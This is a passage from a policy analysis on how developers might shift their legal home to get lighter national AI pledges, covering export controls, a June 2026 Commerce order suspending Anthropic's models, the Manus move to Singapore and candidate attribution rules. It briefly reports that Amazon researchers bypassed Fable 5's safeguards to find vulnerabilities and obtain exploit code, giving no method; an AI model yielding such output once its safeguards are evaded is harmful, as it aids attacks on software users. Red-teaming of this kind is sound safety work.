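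American export law could obstruct such a transfer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that the law treats a company formed outside the United States as a foreign person, even if its parent is American. If the Commerce Department required a licence for a model, the developer would need one before sending the model's weights (the numerical values it learns in training) to its own foreign subsidiary. But no general rule on weights is in force. The Biden administration created a control category for them in January 2025, and the Trump administration formally removed it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A change of owner that leaves the weights on American servers may not count as an export.

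Putting a foreign parent above the American company is more expensive, because shareholders have to exchange their shares and the American tax rule on inversions may cancel the tax benefit. An attribution rule based on where the top company was incorporated would then assign the developer to the foreign state. The original company would still own its American data centres and employ its American staff, and American law would apply to both.

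The location of the new parent's headquarters could also affect the supply of chips. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand. The rule exempts recipients whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, though Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that these shipments must be reported monthly. A developer with a Singaporean parent on paper and its real headquarters in San Francisco could probably still use the exemption. If its executives moved to Singapore, it would lose the exemption, and exporters would need licences to send it new chips in any of the five countries. If the headquarters were in China, suppliers would need a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that gave the group more computing power than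 roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

The most expensive move is to take the staff, chips and weights abroad. Most tests of a company's nationality would then point to the new state, but American law would still apply to the chips. Exporting chips to about 40 countries already required a licence before November, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Britain is not one of them, so a developer could probably ship chips there today, though the Commerce Department could change the list. The department also keeps some control after the chips arrive. If a foreign data centre starts using its chips to serve Chinese companies on a large scale, it needs American permission, even for chips it installed earlier, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). By contrast, when a ship leaves Panama's register, Panama loses its authority over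 it as flag state.

### The case that developers will escape

Nussbaum thought AI would be at least as hard to regulate as offshore finance. Software and data cross borders almost instantly, and investigators in one country struggle to find or seize them in another. National rules differ and change quickly, which gives lawyers and consultants many gaps to exploit. Governments also compete for investment, so some will offer lighter rules. Shipowners avoid regulation even though anyone can track a ship, so Nussbaum's comparison with ships suggests that software would be even harder to control.

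But a shipowner who chooses Liberia's flag avoids the home state's rules by changing the registration, and doesn't need to hide the ship, which has its flag and home port painted on it. The ease of tracking a ship therefore matters much less than Nussbaum assumed. His comparison is good evidence that developers could exploit a rule based on registration, but it does little to show that one could hide a frontier training run, which needs a large data centre. His warning is more convincing for finished models, because a copy of the weights fits on ordinary storage and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

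Nussbaum also expected governments to make large technology firms check their customers, much as banks must look for money laundering. The November 2026 chip rule does some of this. The Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls (BIS, 2026) said the rule should stop foreign companies from using data centres in third countries to get around chip restrictions. Suppliers are expected to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, the supplier must resolve the matter before going ahead.

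Some writers would welcome developers moving to escape regulation. Human Progress' *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI*, first published in July 2025, uses the phrase "flags of convenience" approvingly. It argues that regulation protects established companies and gives officials too much power, and that competition between governments would improve their rules, just as a Burger King across the street improves the local McDonald's. It warns that licensing could drive AI out of the United States, as it argues regulation drove out shipping. By its figures, the American share of world shipping capacity fell from 50% in the 1950s to 0.57% today.

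The article names four countries that could benefit:

- Singapore, for its low corporate taxes, research grants and strong legal protections.
- Estonia, for its online incorporation and zero tax on reinvested profits.
- The United Arab Emirates, for its free zones and corporate taxes of 0–9%.
- El Salvador, for its zero tax on technology companies' income and capital gains.

These attractions mainly suit startups, and the article recommends Estonia for small teams and El Salvador for early-stage companies. A frontier developer would also need huge amounts of electricity and huge numbers of chips. In Estonia it would still be subject to the EU's AI Act, and Singapore is now one of the five countries that need chip licences. The shipping figures also overstate the effect of regulation, because the United States had built an exceptionally large fleet during the Second World War and its share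 would have fallen anyway.

A more serious weakness of the restaurant comparison is that a customer who chooses badly bears the consequences, while a developer that chooses a careless pledging state may cause harm in other countries. Competition would then reward the state that ignored the harm. A pledge treaty would exist largely to deal with such harm, so the argument for competition is stronger for taxes and paperwork than for safety rules.

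### The case that they cannot leave

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that the US government could easily stop a developer from leaving and probably would. It considers a company that wants to escape American power completely and so has to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property. The president could block most of this without asking Congress.

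The export regulations already cover advanced chips, and taking a chip abroad counts as an export even if its owner doesn't sell it. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, but a frontier developer would need to move millions. It could not do this secretly, because the chips sit in large data centres and hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know.

The president could stop the flow of money under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets him freeze assets and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest after he declares an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. A company that left its chips behind would still have to pay foreign landlords and suppliers, so it could not easily avoid this law. People who break either set of rules can go to prison.

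The staff could leave with their own savings and start a new company abroad, but Redwood Research thinks they would fall behind their competitors. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all of their AI data centres in the United States. The US government could also press chip manufacturers, which depend on American equipment and software, not to supply the new company. The company could not raise money from American investors or use any international bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States. Without a bank, it would struggle even to pay salaries.

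Redwood Research also expects the government to intervene if a frontier developer tried to leave, and its essay compares such a departure to Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 called American dominance in AI a "national security imperative", and both parties in Congress have supported limits on chip exports. The Trump administration has allowed some chip sales abroad, but those sales earn money for American companies and the administration can stop them later. Bringing back a developer that had left would be much harder. Redwood Research therefore thinks that companies can no longer use the threat of relocating to bargain against regulation.

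This argument is strong for chips and money but weaker for weights. The essay assumes that moving intellectual property out of the country would be illegal, but no standing control category now covers weights, so the government would first have to impose a restriction. IEEPA also bars the president from restricting "informational materials", an exception that might cover an AI model, according to Harvard Law Review. The evidence on location is also incomplete. Redwood Research says it found no good estimates of where each developer's computing power is, so it relies on where the cloud companies have built or plan to build.

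More importantly for a treaty, the essay is about leaving the United States entirely. It says that a company that kept using American cloud providers would still be within the government's power. A developer that only wants a different pledging state can accept that. It can form a subsidiary in that state, leave every chip in Virginia or Texas, and still benefit from a more lenient pledge if the attribution rule is based on place of incorporation. The move would probably attract little attention, and the government might have no reason to stop it.

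The US government might even prefer to let a developer's foreign subsidiary answer to a lenient pledging state while the staff, chips and weights stay at home. When American officials tolerated foreign flags in the 1950s, the United States kept much of its practical influence over the ships while another state took on the legal duties. A similar arrangement for AI would be consistent with Redwood Research's assumption that the government wants to hold on to the company, because the government would give away only the treaty duty.

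### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any "foreign persons", including its own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Because it could not check users' nationality in real time, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said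 it disagreed with the order but would obey it.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models it tested, including some from competitors.

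The controls ended in two stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited set of American organisations, about 100 according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the government's letter mentioned no change to the restrictions on Fable 5. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

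By then Anthropic had trained a new safety filter, which it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also rejected harmless coding requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, prompt warnings about serious misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said he lifted the ban because the company had agreed to deal with security risks.

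A pledging state would want much the same things from a developer. The United States got them in eighteen days, without a new law, because it could cut the company off from its customers. A small state where the developer had only a registered subsidiary could ask for the same information, but it couldn't make a comparable threat if the developer refused.

A foreign subsidiary might also have been of little help under the order, because a company formed abroad would itself have counted as a foreign person. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from four members of Congress, described the controls as covering re-exports as well as exports. If Anthropic had already sent Fable 5 to a subsidiary in Ireland, the subsidiary would apparently have needed an American licence to pass the model on to a customer in France.

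### How far does that power go?

The Commerce Department may have exceeded its legal authority. It used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company confidentially that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says such letters are fairly common for chip equipment going to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The regulation cited in the letter deals with military intelligence uses in particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter covered foreigners from every country.

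Another legal difficulty is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under the rules on "deemed exports", releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or source code, and the Commerce Department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that users can train a copy of the model on its answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review doubts that this argument is enough, because the regulations do not treat a mere possibility of access as a release.

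A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew it. The four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether the department had skipped a required review by other agencies. Jeffrey Kessler, who is in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the review had not taken place and was not necessary, according to S&P Global (2026).

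These doubts did not help Anthropic on the evening of 12 June. A developer that wins in court months later has still lost its customers in the meantime, so even a legally weak order can be effective. However, the government was controlling who could use a model and did not have to stop a company from moving, so the episode is little evidence of whether it would object to a change of legal home on paper. Graylin and Rosenwasser, two policy analysts, also argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. But their objection is mainly about other countries' access to the technology, and a government could fail to stop foreign rivals and still firmly control its own developers.

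The order may also have given developers a reason to leave. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein called it a "standardless export letter". The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and some commentators suspected that the government was singling the company out. An opinion piece in CounterPunch urged AI companies to move their legal homes and operations to countries that promised not to interfere, in return for investment and a reasonable tax rate. But a government that readily issues such orders seems more likely to issue another one against a company that tries to leave.

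### When would evasion pay?

Law and technology scholars Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game between governments and companies. First, a government decides whether to regulate. If it does, each company chooses to adapt to the rules or evade them. The government then either tolerates any evasion or enforces the rules more strictly, perhaps against conduct abroad. Finally, a company that dislikes the outcome can withdraw from the market.

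They expect companies to comply when evasion costs more than compliance, or when they fear that the government will respond with something tougher. For a developer choosing a pledging state, this can be written as a simple condition. Moving pays if:

savings from the lighter pledge > cost of the move + (chance of a response × loss if it comes)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a lighter pledge saves a developer $180 million a year. A paper subsidiary costs $10 million a year to run, and a hostile response from a government would cost the developer $1 billion. The subsidiary saves money on average as long as the yearly chance of such a response is below 17%. Moving the real business would cost $2 billion a year, so the developer would lose money even if no government objected.

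Now suppose the stricter pledge would stop a training run that the developer expects to be worth $5 billion that year. Using the subsidiary would be profitable even if the $1 billion response were certain. A full relocation, at a total cost of $3 billion, would also be profitable if the home government allowed it. To deter the developer from using the subsidiary, governments would need a response that cost it about $5 billion. An order like the one in June might be severe enough if it lasted for months, but a fine of a few million dollars would not be.

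How likely a response is depends on which government would have to act. In shipping, home governments largely tolerated foreign flags, and port states organised regular inspections only much later. An AI developer's home government has stronger tools, but it might tolerate a move that exists only on paper for the same reasons American officials tolerated the Liberian flag. Governments in the developer's main markets have less reason to be lenient, because their own citizens are exposed to the risks.

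A developer can also respond to those governments by leaving their markets or withholding products. Lancieri and colleagues note that Google left China rather than follow its censorship rules, and that Meta and Apple have delayed or held back AI products in Europe. A threat to close a market is therefore weaker when the developer can earn enough elsewhere.

For an American developer, the most lenient pledging state might well be the United States. In 2025 Lancieri and colleagues thought the Trump administration's removal of federal safety requirements could attract companies that wanted looser rules. If the United States joined a treaty and pledged very little, its developers would have no need for a subsidiary in a small state, and some foreign developers might try to become American. A rule that tied each developer firmly to its home state would stop developers from switching states to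 get a weaker pledge, but it would not strengthen the American pledge.

### How the two compare

There are also far fewer frontier developers than ships, perhaps a dozen depending on where one draws the line, and their home governments know each of them. A ship can leave a large registry almost unnoticed, but a developer is unlikely to leave its home state quietly. Because there are so few developers, a small state could gain a great deal of influence, and possibly money, by attracting just one.

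The deepest legal difference is jurisdiction. A ship spends much of its time on the high seas, where its flag state normally has exclusive authority over it. A developer's employees and data centres are always in some state's territory, and its customers are in many others, so all of those states keep some power over it, whichever state makes the pledge. Data centres in space, which CounterPunch suggests as a distant possibility, would be more like ships, because the Outer Space Treaty leaves jurisdiction over a spacecraft with the state that registers it.

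| | Merchant ship | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of moving | Low, since the owner can change the registration by email | Low for a subsidiary, high for a new parent, and possibly prohibitive for staff and chips |
| Number of firms | Thousands of owners | Perhaps a dozen developers |
| Home state's interest in keeping it | Often limited, apart from taxes, jobs and wartime needs | Very strong in the United States, though mainly in keeping the real business |
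| Exclusive jurisdiction | Yes, for the flag state on the high seas, with a few exceptions | No, because several states have territory, staff or customers involved |
| Need for market access | High for ordinary trade, but the dark fleet can avoid strict ports | High for sales and chips, but a developer can withhold a model from one market |

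## What has happened when AI companies moved, or were invited to?

The best-documented move by an AI company is Manus's. The startup left Beijing for Singapore in 2025, mainly to get access to American money, and within six months agreed to sell itself to Meta. The Chinese government undid the sale but let the company stay in Singapore. There is no public evidence that any frontier developer has moved to another country to get lighter safety rules. When British politicians courted Anthropic in 2026, it expanded in London but remained an American company.

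### From Beijing to Singapore

Critics call it "Singapore-washing" when a Chinese company moves its headquarters or legal home to Singapore so that investors and governments will treat it as less Chinese. The fashion retailer Shein moved its headquarters there in 2021, and TikTok set up an international head office there while fighting an American ban. Gordon (2026), in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, judged that neither move had worked. TikTok still faced the ban, and Shein had not managed to list its shares anywhere.

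Engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, a company formed in April 2022, built the early version of Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as coding and market research with little supervision. Around 2023, a company with almost the same name, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., appeared in Singapore, according to a Chinese disputes lawyer writing for Chambers. The business therefore had a company in Singapore about two years before its staff moved there.

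Manus released its agent in March 2025 and soon raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm. American rules largely bar investment in Chinese AI companies, and the US Treasury asked about the money. Manus moved almost immediately afterwards, according to Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026). *Manus AI’s ‘De-China’ Playbook Is a Trap* (Thorbecke, July 2025), a column, described how the three co-founders went to Singapore while the company reportedly cut all its jobs in China and removed posts from Chinese social media.

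The move helped Manus get around American limits on investing in Chinese AI and Chinese limits on sending technology and capital abroad (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). It may also have made advanced American chips easier to buy. By December the company claimed more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue and had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

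On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. Press reports put the price between $2 billion and $2.5 billion, though neither company published a figure. Meta promised that Manus would have "no continuing Chinese ownership" and would close its remaining operations in China.

### The order to undo the sale

In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would assess whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports, data transfers and investment abroad. By late March two Manus executives in China were apparently unable to leave. The Financial Times reported that the government had barred two co-founders from leaving, while the Wall Street Journal described the restriction as guidance rather than a formal ban. The ministry said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter.

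On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, prohibited the foreign acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it. The agency had never used its review of foreign investment to unwind a major technology deal, according to the South China Morning Post. It announced the decision in one sentence without giving reasons, and Chinese law allows no appeal.

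An American company had bought a Singaporean one, so it was not obvious why Chinese investment law applied. The law covers foreign investment made "directly or indirectly", and the order refers to the Manus "project" instead of the shares in the Singapore company. The lawyer in Chambers suggests that if the project includes the work done in Beijing, Meta was investing indirectly in something that began in China. But the order does not define the project, so other companies cannot tell how much work in China would bring them under the same rule.

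Beijing also had practical ways to enforce the order, and Manus's registration in Singapore did little to weaken them. Two of the founders were in China, and Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers. Three of Manus's former investors (Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund) planned to cooperate, according to The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms*.

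Undoing the sale took about four months. Meta had already built Manus's technology into its own systems, and the investors had received their money. Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that Meta cut Manus off from its data systems in June while the founders looked for $1 billion to buy the company back. In August, Manus told some users in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that it would delete the data they had generated since the day of the purchase, but that they could save a copy first and restore it afterwards.

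Manus was independent again by early September and run by its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). In October it raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* cites press reports of a $4 billion valuation, twice what Meta had offered. Manus is still based in Singapore, and the two founders appeared at a product launch there in September. It has also started building teams to develop products for the Chinese market.

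### Did Beijing object to the move or to the sale?

Many people in the industry concluded that Beijing keeps its authority over a company that moves abroad. Mohan Belani, a technology entrepreneur in Singapore, told Semafor that founders had assumed moving a company there would free it from China's requirements, and that the Manus case had proved them wrong.

Others thought Beijing had tolerated the move and objected only to the quick sale. Manus had reportedly obtained the government's approval to leave, and it agreed to sell itself to Meta less than six months later. Kyle Chan, a China expert at the Brookings Institution, said anyone normal in the field would have known the sale risked "Beijing's wrath". Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, took the same view in a commentary, *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, whose full title says that the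 order does not prohibit AI companies from going abroad.

The people behind a state-linked account have an obvious interest in reassuring investors, but later events mostly support the account. The government did not make Manus return to Beijing, although it had the founders in the country and could have pressed for more. It also seems to have let them travel again once the sale was undone.

The two readings are compatible. Beijing may have tolerated a headquarters in Singapore because it expected to be able to stop a sale, much as American officials tolerated the Liberian flag in the 1950s. A home government might also tolerate a developer's move to a more lenient pledging state, as long as control of the company did not pass to a rival power.

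The United States has also looked beyond a company's place of registration. TikTok's parent, ByteDance, is registered in the Cayman Islands, but a 2024 US law required it to give up control of TikTok's American business or lose access to the American market. In January 2026 a joint venture owned mostly by American investors took over that business, and ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20%.

### New Chinese rules on offshore companies

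Since the Manus order, Beijing has also made the first step harder. A State Council regulation that took effect on 1 July 2026 treats moving Chinese technology, data or intellectual property into an offshore holding company as an outbound investment. Morgan Lewis' *Regulation on Outbound Investment* (2026) explains that the rule covers individual founders as well as companies. Transfers that may affect national security must go through a security review, and selling assets already held abroad can also require one.

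If the regulation had applied in 2025, Manus might have needed clearance twice, once to move its technology to Singapore and again to sell the company. The government can apply the rules no matter where the holding company is incorporated. The law firm Freshfields expects reviewers to look at where a technology was developed and how it left China. Another firm, Mayer Brown (2026), says even a founder's temporary presence in China might be enough to bring a deal under the regulation. Both firms are forecasting, because the government has not yet published detailed rules on thresholds and procedures.

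The fines are modest for a large deal. An investor can be fined up to 1% of a prohibited investment's value, or $20 million on a $2 billion deal, and a responsible manager up to 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000). The greater deterrent is that the authorities can confiscate the gains, order the investor to dispose of the assets and ban it from investing abroad for one to three years. Beijing is also reportedly restricting foreign travel by AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to Semafor's *China tightens rules on outbound investment*.

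China's securities regulator is putting a different kind of pressure on offshore companies. Many Chinese startups use a red-chip structure, in which a company registered abroad, often in a tax haven, controls the business in China. In November 2026, according to Reuters' sources, the regulator told law firms that red-chip companies formed after new listing rules in March 2023 must move their legal home to China before they can list shares abroad. The Straits Times carried the Reuters report as *Beijing to bar young ‘red-chip’ firms from listing outside mainland China*.

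Approvals had already fallen sharply. The regulator had let only six red-chip companies list in Hong Kong so far in 2026. The same report gives 50 for 2025, but a figure it attributes to the law firm Han Kun implies no more than about 26.

### Developers that may move back to China

In the spring of 2026, The Information reported that the Chinese developers Moonshot AI, StepFun and DeepRoute.ai were considering moving their legal home back to China. StepFun had started to dissolve its foreign structure and was still working on the change in November. According to The Decoder's *First Chinese AI startups are reportedly ditching offshore structures*, the process takes six to twelve months and could make it harder to raise money from foreign investors.

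Moonshot and StepFun are closer to frontier developers than Manus is, because they train their own general-purpose models. Their plans suggest that a government can influence a developer's choice of legal home by controlling something the developer wants, such as permission to sell shares. But a developer can change its legal home without moving its work. Moonshot and StepFun already do most of their business in China, so changing their registration may do little to improve supervision of their models.

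Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are incorporated in the Cayman Islands. If an AI treaty assigned each developer to the state where its ultimate parent company was incorporated, the Cayman Islands would be responsible for three of China's largest AI developers. The islands are a British territory and Britain conducts their foreign relations, so Britain might have to make the pledge, though it would have little practical power over data centres and engineers in China.

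Some founders may respond by never setting up a Chinese company. DIGITIMES Asia's *Meta's Manus deal further exacerbates Chinese startups' exodus to Singapore and US* reports that many now incorporate abroad from the start, but gives no figures. The American rule on inversions has the same gap, since it doesn't cover companies first incorporated abroad. The new Chinese regulation might partly close the gap, because it covers individuals, and a founder who develops technology in China would still have to move it out of the country.

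### How much can Manus tell us?

Manus is a limited comparison for a frontier developer because it did not build its own model. Its agent ran on large language models from Western companies, so it had no frontier weights to export and no training data centre to leave behind. Moving about a hundred people is also much easier than moving thousands of engineers and the chips they use.

Manus moved to Singapore because it wanted American investment, and it later accepted an American buyer. Nothing in the public record suggests that it chose Singapore for lighter AI safety rules. The case is better evidence of how a home government will act to keep control of a technology. If Beijing would undo the sale of a company without its own model, it would probably intervene at least as firmly in the sale of one that had its own.

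### The invitations to Anthropic

Anthropic received invitations to expand abroad after a dispute with the US government. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 the department designated the company a supply chain risk. Politicians in Europe saw a chance to attract it.

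Sadiq Khan, the Mayor of London, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to criticise the US government's treatment of the company and invite it to expand in the city. In April the Financial Times reported that British officials were preparing proposals ranging from a larger London office to a dual stock-market listing. Austrian politicians appealed to the EU to bring Anthropic to Europe.

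Anthropic took up the least disruptive of these ideas, announcing that month a bigger London office with room for about 800 people, roughly four times its staff there at the time. It kept its headquarters in San Francisco and its incorporation in Delaware. The invitations may not have caused the expansion, since Anthropic already had a London office and was growing quickly.

Under a rule based on incorporation, seat of management or ultimate control, a larger office or a London listing would not by itself have changed which state pledges for Anthropic. Britain would have gained jobs and some practical influence, because it can inspect premises and question staff on its territory. But Anthropic would still have depended on the American government, whose export-control order in June also affected British customers.

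In this dispute, Anthropic was also trying to keep restrictions on the use of its models while its government wanted fewer, which is almost the opposite of the problem a flag of convenience would solve. None of the reported offers promised lighter safety rules. In the EU, Anthropic would have faced the AI Act, but the Act already applied to the models it sold there.

This makes the episode a poor test of whether a developer would leave to escape regulation. Anthropic's decision to stay also doesn't show that it was content with the United States. If Redwood Research is right that the American government would stop a frontier developer from leaving, the invitations never gave Anthropic a real choice about where to be based.

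### Threats to leave California and Europe

In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked their plan to restructure the company. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. The company had begun as a charity, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware were examining how the plan would affect the charity's assets and control. Both allowed a revised plan in October. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said he had told California's attorney general that the company would not threaten to leave if the state sued it.

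The discussion might have been a bargaining tactic or ordinary planning for a bad result. Leaving California might not have helped much, because the state could still have claimed authority over charitable assets built up there. A move to another US state, such as Texas, would also not have changed which country pledges for the company.

A year earlier, in August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models, and warned that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed the bill the next month, so the warning was never tested. It was also more about people and new businesses than about OpenAI's own headquarters.

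In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. He had been talking about giving up the EU market. Moving OpenAI's legal home would not have taken it outside the Act if it still operated there. OpenAI later opened an office in Ireland but kept its headquarters in California.

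No frontier developer is confirmed to have moved, but that is only modest evidence that developers would stay put under a treaty. The leading American developers face few binding federal safety rules, so they have little to escape by moving abroad, and no treaty yet lets them choose which state pledges for them. They could have more reason to move if one state's pledge required a developer to stop a valuable training run and another's did not.

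## Which attribution rule would be hardest to exploit?

A rule based on where a developer sells its models would be the hardest to exploit, because the developer would have to give up customers to change the result. But it would usually make several states responsible at once. If a treaty needs a single pledging state, the safest choice is probably the state where the executives and engineers of the whole corporate group work. Even that rule would achieve little if that state pledges almost nothing. No AI treaty with national pledges exists, so the rules and safeguards here are inferences from shipping and company law, except where a named author has proposed them.

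### One developer and two moves

Suppose a developer is incorporated in state A, but its founders, its executives and most of its staff live and work in state B. The founders together hold most of the votes. The developer trains its models in a data centre in state C and sells them mainly in B and D. A small state, S, has made a much lighter pledge than the others.

The developer could put a new parent company in S at the top of the group without moving any staff. Shareholders would exchange their shares for shares in the parent, and the company in A would still own the models. Alternatively, the developer could leave the company in A at the top and transfer the models to a new subsidiary in S, again without moving staff.

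| Rule | Before | After a new parent in S | After a subsidiary in S owns the models | Could no state, or several, be responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | A | A if the rule goes by the models' owner, S if it goes by the top company | S if the rule goes by the models' owner, A if it goes by the top company | **None or several**, if A and S apply the rule to different companies |
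| Seat of management | B | B, or S if only board meetings count | B, or S if only board meetings count | **Several**, if the executives work in different countries |
| Ultimate control | B | B, or S if the rule stops at the parent company | B | **None**, if no shareholder has control |
| Place of training | C | C | C | **Several**, if the developer splits the training |
| Market of deployment | B and D | B and D | B and D | **Several** from the start, or **none** if the developer keeps a model to itself |

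Drafters cannot fix the incorporation rule by specifying which company counts. If they choose the company that owns the models, the developer can get around the rule through the subsidiary. If they choose the company at the top, it can do so through the new parent. If they leave the choice open, A might disclaim the developer because its parent is now in S, while S disclaims it because the models still belong to a company in A. In much the same way, Apple's Irish subsidiary was tax resident in neither Ireland nor the United States.

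### What would it cost to change the result?

Place of incorporation is the easiest of the five to change. Neither move affects the place of training, but the developer can change that separately by renting a data centre in another state for its next model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on regulating AI through computing providers, warned that developers might move their workloads to countries with lower standards. The engineers could stay in B and run the job remotely. However, S would need a very large data centre, and export controls might keep it from getting the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that states could use export controls and energy policy to keep AI hardware in cooperative countries, which would make a rule based on place of training harder to exploit.

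A rule based on training also has to define training. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that industry observers estimated the later stages took 10–20% of a model's training compute, and that many expected the share to grow. The usual assumption had been about 1%. These stages can make a model much more capable. A developer could run the long first stage in C and the last stage in S, then argue that the finished model came from S.

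If officials count only board meetings, a developer can move its seat of management just by flying its directors to meetings in another state. If they count senior executives, perhaps a few dozen people would have to move with their families. Counting engineers too would raise the number to hundreds or thousands.

If a company is attributed to the state of whoever ultimately controls it, founders are unlikely to avoid the rule by giving up control, but officials still have to decide which state a founder belongs to. Nationality would be a poor test, since Nottebohm acquired a new one in eleven days. Residence is better, but three founders could change the result for the whole company by moving to S. The rule also gives no answer for a company like Microsoft, which has no dominant shareholder. Control is more useful for identifying which companies belong to the same group, and the location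 of the group's staff can then determine the state.

If customers in D pay the developer $4 billion a year, it must give up those sales to escape D, and it is still responsible to B. The developer could get around this in two ways. It could keep a model to itself and use it to trade on financial markets, an example Ball and Ramakrishnan give of risky internal use. Or it could let someone else sell the model in D. Under the EU's guidelines, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), if a developer clearly excludes the European market, a firm that brings the model there anyway takes over the developer's role.

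The EU closes part of the first gap. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company's internal use of a model can count as placing it on the market if the use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A developer that used a model only to speed up its own research might still fall outside this definition.

### Which companies count as the developer?

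Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that American law should regulate the large companies that develop frontier AI and focus less on particular models or uses. For example, they suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development last year or plans to do so this year. They recognise that a developer could divide its spending. If the company in A spent $800 million and the subsidiary in S $700 million, neither would reach the limit, although the group had spent $1.5 billion.

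Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to deal with such tricks. Courts sometimes "pierce the veil" and hold a company's owners responsible for its obligations. Bankruptcy judges can pool the assets and debts of related companies. Labour law can treat companies as a single employer if they share management and operations, and banking law tests for common control. They also expect evasion to be obvious, because only five to ten American firms work at the frontier.

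They were writing about which companies a domestic law should cover, so using their idea to choose a pledging state is an inference. Common control seems the best starting point, because officials can often establish it from share registers and voting agreements. The parent in S, the company in A and the subsidiary would then count as one developer whose people work in B, so neither move would change the pledging state.

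A common-control test would miss companies linked only by contracts. Suppose friendly investors set up an independent company in S, which buys the models and hires the original developer to do all the work. The labour-law test might treat the two as one. So might Ball and Ramakrishnan's broader phrase, "related entities acting in concert", but it could also cover too many companies. Amazon and Google, for example, own stakes in Anthropic, sell it computing power and train their own models, but it would be absurd to treat all three as one developer. A treaty might add a company to a group without common control only if the group does most of that company's technical work.

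California has adopted a more limited kind of grouping. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its heaviest duties on frontier AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and McGuireWoods (2025) notes that this includes the revenue of affiliates. A subsidiary with no sales of its own can therefore still meet the threshold. But affiliates' revenue counts only towards that threshold. The duties fall on whoever "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

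That wording would stop the developer from shifting responsibility for an existing model by selling it to the subsidiary, because the company in A trained it. It might not work for the next model, because the subsidiary could sign the contract for the data centre and then claim to have initiated the training.

### Substance, and what happens without it

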